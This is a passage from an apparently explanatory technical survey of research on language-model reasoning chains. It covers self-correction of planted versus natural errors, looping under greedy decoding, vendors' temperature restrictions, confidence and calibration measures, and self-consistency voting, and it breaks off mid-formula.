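Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared planted and natural errors directly. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted one or more false steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then gave each model chains that stopped just after an error, which was either planted or made by a twin model trained only on correct chains.

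The models detected a much smaller share of natural errors than of planted ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B detected 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma-3-1B detected 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen detected 78% of natural errors on multiplication but fixed only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

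The natural multiplication errors were of the same kind as the planted ones. The program that planted errors reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly within 10,000 tries. But the natural errors occurred where the models tended to go wrong, rather than at random places. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 or 1.0 didn't significantly increase how many errors the models fixed.

These models were tiny, and their training didn't include the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Larger models can often fix an error but fail to start. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without reasoning training the same false statement in two places, either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. All runs used temperature 0. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

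1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors without the added word and 86.8% with it. With reasoning on, it recovered from about as many (84.3%). Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the usual instruction-and-answer datasets, most examples contain no words such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples written by reasoning models contain dozens.

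Those figures again come mostly from errors that somebody planted or another model made. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answer in the remaining cases. The test is harsh because it leaves out every error that a model had already repaired while writing, but its results agree with Wu and colleagues' finding that natural errors are harder to fix.

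Some natural errors still leave the final answer correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 on artificial grade-school problems for which a program can check the whole chain. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid chain.

Visible attempts at correction don't reliably indicate that the final answer will be right. *AbductionBench* (2026) studied chains in which eight models looked for the best explanation of some evidence. Around the middle of the chain, backtracking and expressions of doubt were more common when the final answer was wrong. Hard questions probably cause both the doubt and the wrong answers, so this correlation doesn't show that backtracking is harmful.

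### Counting errors after the first one

A natural error from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it is hard to count the errors in a chain. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked it to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), which is 147. It wrote:

5 + 9 = 14

7 × 14 = 98

98 + 7 = 105

All three equations are true, but the model made a mistake in the second line by multiplying before it had finished the brackets. The third line is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, like "4 + 6 = 10" in the cafeteria problem. Checking each line against the one before it gives one error, while comparing each line with a correct solution gives two. In a chain of 100 steps that goes wrong at step 10, the first method could give 1 error and the second 91.

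People disagree about such steps. Four of the researchers labelled about 700 steps from arithmetic and logic problems, with at least two people labelling each step. They agreed on 87.3%, but most steps were plainly correct, and agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect). Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier error, so Zhao and colleagues kept each chain only up to its first wrong step.

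After the cut, each chain contains at most one wrong step, which allows a rough estimate of how often natural errors reach the final answer. Llama's GSM8K chains had 8,737 steps left after the cut, and 6.6% of them were wrong, so about 580 chains contained an error. Llama's accuracy was 75.8%, so about 320 of the 1,319 test problems ended in a wrong answer. If the labels are right and every wrong answer comes from a wrong step, about 55% of the chains with an error ended in a wrong answer and 45% still reached the right one.

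Jia and Mu found that the same Llama model adopted only 12.4% of planted errors on GSM8K. The gap is consistent with the idea that a model's own errors are more dangerous than planted ones, but part of it must come from the questions, since natural errors are more common on problems that are hard for the model. The estimate also relies on labels from a larger Llama model. On the arithmetic and logic problems, those labels matched human labels on 84.1% of steps, with a kappa of only 0.26.

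### Cutting a chain and finishing it again

Researchers can also study natural chains without labelling any steps. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) sampled complete chains from five open reasoning models, cut each one after 75% of its tokens and had the model write a new ending. *Prefix consistency* measures how often the new ending reaches the original answer. The method needs random sampling because greedy decoding would produce the same ending each time.

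The next table gives some of the results. They cover only problems on which the model had produced both right and wrong answers. FrontierScience-Olympiad is a set of hard science questions.

| Model | Test | Right answer came back | Wrong answer came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| Ministral3-14B | AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 26.1% |
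| Nemotron2-9B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test, with gaps of 7 to 60 percentage points. In most combinations, a chain that first gave a wrong answer usually gave a different one the second time, so its first three-quarters hadn't fixed the outcome. The new answer could still be wrong, since a hard problem has many possible wrong answers.

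Iwase and colleagues use the difference to improve voting. They give an answer more weight when it appears in both the original chain and its new ending. Suppose a question has only two possible answers. Let π be the solve rate, r_C the chance that a right answer comes back and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. When the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same weight, so only the pairs that agree can decide the vote. With enough chains, the right answer wins if

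π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W

which is the same as

π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With GPT-OSS-120B's averages on FrontierScience-Olympiad, the threshold solve rate is 0.223 / (0.660 + 0.223), or about 25%. An ordinary majority vote between two answers needs a solve rate above 50%. Across the 20 combinations, the weighted vote matched ordinary voting's best accuracy using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

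### Losing the right answer

The same table shows how often a model loses a right answer when it rewrites the last quarter of a chain. If the original ending was right and the new one gives a different answer, the new one must be wrong. This happened in 4.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's new endings on AIME and 34% on FrontierScience-Olympiad, and in 55% of Nemotron2-9B's on FrontierScience-Olympiad.

A model can abandon a result that its own steps support. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek-R1's correct working for 38,697,082 × 4,133,991 and changed one digit of the product, turning 159,973,388,714,262 into 159,973,389,714,262. They put the altered working into a new prompt as the model's earlier thoughts. DeepSeek-R1 had solved the problem unaided, but it now adopted the false product, although the steps before it were still correct. In some cases a model favoured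 the right answer while reasoning but gave the altered number in its final reply.

Cui and colleagues tested models on six word problems with one changed digit. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao always adopted the false digit, while o3-mini never did. Stating in the prompt that the earlier reasoning contained errors made no difference for Kimi or Doubao. On plain addition and multiplication, the models generally resisted the errors better when more digits were wrong. The test was very small and used models from early 2025, so the ranking of the models means little now.

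Switches also occur naturally. In Bigelow and colleagues' question about the actress, a forking token turned the chain away from the answer that had been most likely until then. Researchers can look for such switches by stopping a chain at regular points, asking for an answer each time and checking whether a right answer later disappears. But a model that is guessing produces the same pattern. If it picks at random among four options at each of nine stopping points, the probability that it will pick the right one at least once is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%, even if its final answer is wrong.

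A better test is to sample many new endings from the point where the right answer appeared. If most of them keep that answer, the original chain's ending was an unlikely one. If most of them lose it, the model may have been guessing, or its later reasoning may regularly lead it to a wrong answer, and the endings alone aren't enough to tell which.

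## Repetition at low temperature, and the settings developers now allow

A chain can also fail by never reaching an answer. In *looping*, the model repeats the same text or reasoning and makes no further progress, often until it hits the limit on output tokens. The user pays for all those tokens and usually gets no answer.

Older models such as GPT-2 also repeated themselves at low temperatures. The problem lessened as models grew and instruction training improved, but it returned with reasoning models, whose long chains of thought often restate points and start over.

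### How often reasoning models loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Each model generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per response. The study counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

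| Model | Responses that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

All nine models looped less as the temperature rose, and larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The exact percentages are less certain than 1,200 responses per model would suggest, because greedy decoding gives nearly the same text each time. The 20 responses to each problem are close to copies, so each figure is based on about 60 separate cases.

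The repetition test is strict. When Pipis and colleagues loosened it to count any run of 10 tokens that appeared 10 times, the share of QwQ-32B's responses it flagged rose from 4% to 49%. But nearly all the extra responses they inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. The strict test, however, misses a model that keeps deriving the same fact in different words.

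Most of the models looped more on harder problems. The team ranked the problems in each 15-question exam by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five easiest with the five hardest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, started to present it and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." These loops began after the models had finished the mathematics, which they did less often on harder problems.

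The OpenThinker3 results offer the best clue to why models loop. Both OpenThinker3 models were trained by *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, in this case from chains written by QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often. But the smaller student looped in 30% of its greedy responses and the teacher in 4%, so most of the student's looping must come from errors in what it learned.

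### When the next step is hard to pick out

Suppose that at some point in a problem, the teacher's chains take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to imitate because the fact is already in the text. The correct next step depends on the problem, and a weak student may not be able to distinguish it from several other plausible steps.

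Training pushes the student to give high probability to whatever the teacher wrote next. Let p be the share of the time that the teacher restates and n the number of steps that look alike to the student. If each of these is the correct one equally often, the student's average loss is

loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

Here q₀ is the probability that the student gives to restating, and q₁ to qₙ are the probabilities it gives to the n steps. Pipis and colleagues prove that the loss is smallest when

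q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, restating keeps its probability of 0.30, while each of the five steps gets 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. The student assigns a total probability of 0.70 to moving forward, but restating is its most probable single action. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, returns to much the same position and restates it again. Three lookalike steps are enough to cause this, since 0.7 / 3 is about 0.23. With two, each gets 0.35 and greedy decoding moves forward, though it may pick the wrong one.

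The next table shows how temperature affects this student if each action is a single token and the student's action probabilities stay the same on every visit.

| Temperature | Chance of restating | Average restatements before a new step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 408 |
| → 0 | 1 | the student never moves on |

A higher temperature gets the student out of the loop, but each new step it takes has a one-in-five chance of being right at every temperature in the table.

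Pipis and colleagues tested the idea with a small maze in which each move is one token. The model goes from a start point to a hub where five paths begin, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, each move went toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Following a path is easy because each point on it has only one exit, but choosing the right path at the hub is hard to learn.

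They trained a model with about 85 million parameters on this task. With greedy decoding, it often shuttled between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, although choosing a path at random would succeed in 20%. At the higher temperatures they tried, it did about as well as random choice. When the paths were shorter, the model learned to choose correctly, and looping almost disappeared even with greedy decoding. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper, for which the team retrained the maze models after a reader found a bug. The bug didn't affect the AIME results.)

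OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in a similar loop on an AIME problem with greedy decoding. In the problem, the letters A to L are paired at random, and each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then repeated that each word is its two letters in order, until it ran out of tokens.

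Pipis and colleagues cut the chain just before the final loop and had each model continue it, to see whether progress was possible from that point. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped again. None of the teacher's did, although some missed a case and gave the wrong answer. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a key insight, such as that no pair can consist of two letters from H to L. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the student's count rose to 8.

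### When the same mistake comes back

A chain can also loop while still taking new steps. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly found that the digits in the even positions must add up to 18. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the digits in the other three even positions to add up to 18.

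That would make the last digit 0, which isn't one of the available digits. The model detected the contradiction and restarted the argument, but it made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times in a row.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a different version of the maze. In the training examples, the search took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end and went back to the start if the goal wasn't there. A model that had learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.20 on every visit to the hub.

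The trained model gave the paths nearly equal probabilities, but its small errors tended to favour the same path on later visits. Suppose the probabilities are 0.22, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19. A difference of 0.02 hardly affects sampling at T = 1, but greedy decoding takes the first path every time, even after that path has led to a dead end.

With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 44% of mazes and took its most-used path about 12 times on average. Its most probable choice at the hub stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Part of this preference comes from the model's learned probabilities rather than from copying its last move, because its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second choice.

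Sampling almost completely solved the problem, with accuracy of about 99% at every temperature above 0 that the team tried. The greedy model also solved every maze, and never repeated a path, when it was trained on examples that were slightly less likely to repeat one.

### Why loops are hard to leave

Once a loop begins, each repetition makes the next one more likely. In both AIME examples, the highest next-token probability rose toward 1 after the final loop started. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found on running sums, except that here the model copies a passage whether or not it contains an error.

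Looping may come from the training data, since some web pages repeat the same text many times. In the maze with the 0.7 and 0.3 moves, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with an endless loop between the start and the hub. The retrained model behaved almost normally at first, but the longer it looped, the closer its probability of jumping back came to 1. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from about 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

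A better model can also get stuck when it continues from a long loop. In the problem about divisibility by 22, the student ended up in a second loop, repeatedly listing the same few sums of three digits. When the teacher continued greedily from that point, it looped in all five tries, although it had escaped the earlier contradiction every time. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the student's confused text may have affected the teacher.

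If every token in a loop has a probability of 0.999, a model sampling at T = 1 still has a 55% chance of repeating a 30-token passage exactly 20 more times without changing it. A temperature of 1 is therefore better at preventing a loop than at breaking one that has run for a long time.

### What a higher temperature leaves unsolved

How much temperature helps depends on the size of the error in the model's probabilities. At T = 0.2, a choice with a probability of 0.22 is sampled only 1.6 times as often as one with 0.20, so the sampler soon takes other paths. A choice with 0.30 is sampled 45 times as often as one with 0.14, so the sampler mostly repeats it.

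The maze results at temperature 1 show the same difference. The model's routes were as short as a perfect learner's, about 30 tokens each, when it had only small errors among equally good paths. They were much longer when it couldn't identify the right path. In a version whose training examples sometimes included wrong paths tried at the hub, the model reached the goal 72% of the time and used 67 tokens on average, while a perfect learner needed 25.

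The real models had the same problem. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped, but their responses were still considerably longer than their teacher's. For this reason, Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. They propose changing the training instead, for example by finding the steps in a teacher's chain that the student predicts badly and adding short hints there. They haven't yet tested these hints on real reasoning models.

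### What developers recommend and allow

Developers of reasoning models now often advise against low temperatures. Pipis and colleagues cite the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, where the developers recommend temperatures high enough to avoid looping.

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models. It warns that a lower setting may cause looping or poorer results, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. An older, undated Google page on *model parameters* suggested starting at 0.2 for most purposes. Pipis and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, so Google's warning suggests that looping at low temperature isn't confined to small open models.

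Google then removed the choice from some newer models. According to its documentation, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* ignores any custom value for temperature, top-K or top-P. (Top-K is a cut-off that keeps only the K most likely tokens.) Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to Google's documentation, reports that Google deprecated these settings on July 21, 2026. Google also rejects custom frequency and presence penalties for this model. These penalties were another way to discourage repetition, because they lower the scores of tokens already in the text.

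Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests using the thinking level or a structured output format to make results more predictable. Neither replaces greedy decoding. The thinking level limits how much the model reasons before it replies, and an output format restricts only the form of the answer. A format that requires a whole number for the cafeteria problem would accept either 8 or 9.

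Anthropic's newer models go further and return an error for any temperature other than the default. This restriction began with Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's guide for developers switching to Claude Opus 5, though the company's Ruby library documentation still recommends a temperature closer to 0.0 for analytical tasks. Even on earlier models, according to the guide, a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs".

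The same restriction applies to current Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists temperature among the settings that return an error. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers the company's most capable models, tells developers to leave temperature out, as they did for Claude Fable 5.1. The *Claude Fable 5.1* page on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset.

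A request to Claude Sonnet 5 with a temperature of 0 produces an error when sent directly to Anthropic. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting for that model, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. When a service ignores the setting, a program can keep requesting temperature 0 and receive sampled chains without any warning that it had no effect. Schmalbach, a software developer, raises the same concern about existing Gemini programs in a blog post on Google's change.

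Users of these models can no longer request greedy decoding, so they can't use it to remove chance errors. But a second run may avoid a mistake that greedy decoding would have repeated.

Greedy decoding is still possible with open models, because anyone who runs one on their own computer controls the sampler. All nine models in the AIME tests are open, and greedy decoding produced loops in 4% to 76% of their responses.

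## What a model's confidence says about whether its chain is right

People who can't check a chain themselves often ask how confident the model was. "Confidence" can mean four different quantities, which may give very different impressions of the same answer.

*Token confidence* is a score computed from the model's next-token probabilities. A common version takes the k most probable tokens at one position and averages their negative logarithms:

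c = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

The score is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With k = 3, for example, a position with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 3.1, while one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 1.1. Researchers often set k to 20 and average the score over many positions.

The *final-answer probability* is the chance that the model writes a particular answer after a particular chain. It depends on that one chain, whereas the answer probability adds up the probabilities of all the chains that end in the answer.

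*Stated confidence* is the percentage a model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

*Agreement* is the share of independently sampled chains that end in the same answer. With enough chains, it approaches the answer probability.

In the toy model of the cafeteria problem, 21% of chains contain the error "3 + 6 = 8" in the last sum. When such a chain reaches "The answer is", a real model would give "8" a probability close to 1, because it only has to copy the result. But a user who sampled many chains would see the answer 8 in about a fifth of them and 9 in about three-quarters.

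### Why the final answer looks certain after a wrong step

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how certain a model is of answers that differ from its most common answer to the same question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, wrote 64 chains for each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond. On 69 questions set aside for this test, when a chain disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically assigned odds of at least 780 million to one to the letter it wrote over the next most likely letter.

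The model was therefore almost certain of its answer token in the dissenting chains, even though it usually gave a different answer. Bahuguna infers that the model chooses the answer earlier, somewhere in the working, and that the last token only states it.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tracked how models' answers developed over the chain of thought. They had five open reasoning models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, answer questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They cut each chain at every tenth of its length, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of each answer letter.

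On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the whole chain. Confidence also rose, for both right and wrong answers. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA-Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. On 7–11% of GPQA-Diamond questions, a model that would have been right without reasoning was wrong by the end of its chain.

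The difference came from the chain's content rather than its length. When Ballon and colleagues gave a model an equally long chain from another question, its accuracy stayed near the level without reasoning or fell by up to 18 points. A wrong chain can also mislead a stronger model. Given the first 80% of a weaker model's chain that led to a wrong GPQA-Diamond answer, stronger models answered correctly only 16% to 25% of the time if they had to reply immediately, and 26% to 50% if they could keep reasoning.

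### Calibration

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer as one of two percentages.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
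| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by each row's share of the answers. Here it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The model is overconfident at a stated confidence of 90% and well calibrated at 60%.

A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table is right 66% of the time, so if it always stated 66% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. Researchers measure how well a score separates the two with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score with no information, 1 for a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and 0.55 for this model's confidence.

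A model's final-answer probability can also give a weak hint about which questions it can answer without helping to choose between chains that disagree on the same question. Bahuguna pooled the chains for all 198 questions and found odds above about 22,000 to one at the answer token in 82% of the right chains and 76% of the wrong ones, a small but real difference. Among chains for the same question, Bahuguna found no detectable difference between right and wrong ones.

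### Averages over the whole chain

A score that covers every token might detect an uncertain step that doesn't show in the answer token. The simplest scores average over the whole chain, and most of a chain is wording. Bahuguna's chains had about 600 tokens each, and in a sample of them, entropy averaged 0.2232 over all tokens and 0.2237 without the answer token. The average mostly measured how predictable the wording was.

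*Perplexity* has the same weakness. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a text in which every token has probability 1 has a perplexity of 1. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.999, the perplexity is 1.001. If one of them instead has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to only 1.008.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. Their proof applies to a broad class of language models that copy strings of zeros and ones using greedy decoding. If such a model can confidently copy stretches of any length from one endless pattern, then for every long enough stretch there is another string it copies wrongly, and the correct copies of the two have almost the same perplexity. For example, the two strings could be a long row of zeros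 and the same row ending in a 1. As the row gets longer, the final digit has less effect on the model's probabilities, and a single wrong token hardly changes the perplexity because perplexity is based on an average over all tokens.

In that proof, perplexity is computed on the correct text. An error that the model ranks first is even harder to spot in a chain the model writes itself, because the model considered the wrong token most likely.

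The less accurate of two models can also have the better perplexity. Suppose one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Its average negative log-probability for the correct answers is 0.47. A second model that is right on 85% and always gives its choice a probability of 0.85 averages 0.42, which is better because lower is better. The first model's average is higher because it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 whenever it is wrong.

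### Confidence patterns and chain length

Averaging a chain's token-confidence scores discards their order. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, May 2026) reports that a small neural network could separate right chains from wrong ones using only the sequence of these scores, without the question or the chain's text.

The chains came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model. It answered 1,200 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, and wrote 128 chains per question. For each benchmark, Liu, Liu and Ran trained the network on 600 questions and tested it on 300 others. The scores near the end of a chain were the most informative. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong options, the network did only modestly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and considerably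 better with a 7-billion-parameter one.

They then used the network's scores to weight a vote among the 128 chains. Accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 test questions, the largest gain is about two questions. The comparison included plain voting and simpler confidence scores, but no score based on chain length.

Chain length turned out to matter. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) tested DeepConf, a popular method, on 8,000 chains from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest average. Mallappa compared it with ranking the chains for each question from shortest to longest.

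| AUROC among chains for the same question | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

With length removed, the score did no better than chance on either benchmark. The score tracked length because the lowest value of a drifting signal tends to fall as the signal goes on, just as the coldest day of a year is usually colder than the coldest day of a month. Mallappa found that within single chains on MATH500, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the measured part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the slow drift but keeps the values, reduced the drop to 0.15.

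Token confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong chains, although wrong chains contained slightly more of these words.

After accounting for length, wrong chains still had slightly more rapid token-to-token fluctuation than right ones, but using this signal didn't improve the vote. The two papers can both be right, because a trained network may use patterns that DeepConf's single number misses. But until someone repeats Liu, Liu and Ran's test controlling for length, it's unclear how much of the separation they found between right and wrong chains is due to length. Only 31 of Mallappa's MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and DeepConf's developers reported their gains on much larger models.

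Length isn't a cause of error in itself. Models write more on problems they find hard, and they also get more of those wrong.

### Stated percentages and reasoning effort

Many companies don't let users see a model's token probabilities, so those users can only ask the model how sure it is. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong.

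When the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reason more, the models became more confident in their wrong answers. The effect on calibration depended on whether accuracy also rose. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions where more reasoning rarely supplies a missing fact, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse.

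Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest that the first tokens commit the chain to a guess and later tokens mostly fit that guess, so the model ends up with a long, consistent argument for it whether or not it was right. Their evidence is weak. They used 47 trick questions and a small Llama model, and they report a calibration error of 0.015 at the largest reasoning budget but a gap of more than 0.25 between average confidence and accuracy at every budget. A calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

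Newer models' confidence is also unreliable in some subjects. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. GPT-5.4's calibration error on logic was already 0.483 before solving. In other subjects, the estimates models gave after solving were often better.

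A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

In four models without reasoning, the stated confidence rating predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Ratings on a scale of verbal labels predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the answer letter. One model, Gemma 4 31B, gave a rating of 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers. Kumaran found the same mismatch in four reasoning models, so a high percentage is mainly a sign that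 the model will stand by its answer.

Kumaran's result for letter probabilities looks more favourable than Bahuguna's, but it comes from comparing answers to different questions, so it doesn't show which of several conflicting answers to the same question to trust.

Asking a model to review its reasoning sometimes improves its calibration. Mei and colleagues showed the model its earlier reasoning in a fresh session and asked it to find flaws before rating the answer. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

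### Self-consistency

Self-consistency uses agreement between chains by sampling several and returning the most common answer. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and compared a vote over 40 chains per question with one greedy chain. On GSM8K, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% with PaLM-540B, and from 60.1% to 78.0% with a version of GPT-3 trained on code. The gain was much smaller with UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, which rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Current models solve nearly all GSM8K problems with a single chain.

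Wang and colleagues also tried giving more probable chains more weight in the vote. When they weighted each chain by its average probability per token, PaLM-540B scored 74.1%, about the same as with an unweighted vote, because these averages were almost equal across chains. When they used the full chain probability, which favours short chains, the score fell to 59.9%.

The method relies on right chains agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones do. Suppose the right answer to a question has an answer probability of 0.4. In one case, six wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each. In another, one wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and a second has 0.1. The table gives the approximate chance that the vote is right in each case.

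| Chains in the vote | Errors scatter | One error has 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 40 | 99% | 25% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 2% |

The right answer wins a vote among chains if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. If it isn't, every extra chain makes the vote more likely to be wrong, and the growing agreement makes the wrong answer look better supported.

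### Reasoning and repeated errors

Althoubi (September 2026) reported in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in training and size, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the parameters.

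The study included four more models, two from the Olmo family with reasoning and two from the Gemma family without. Each of the eight resulting set-ups answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times each at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 74,944 chains.

Althoubi measured repeated errors with a *collision index*, the probability that two different wrong chains for the same problem give the same answer. If n chains are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index for that problem is

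C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

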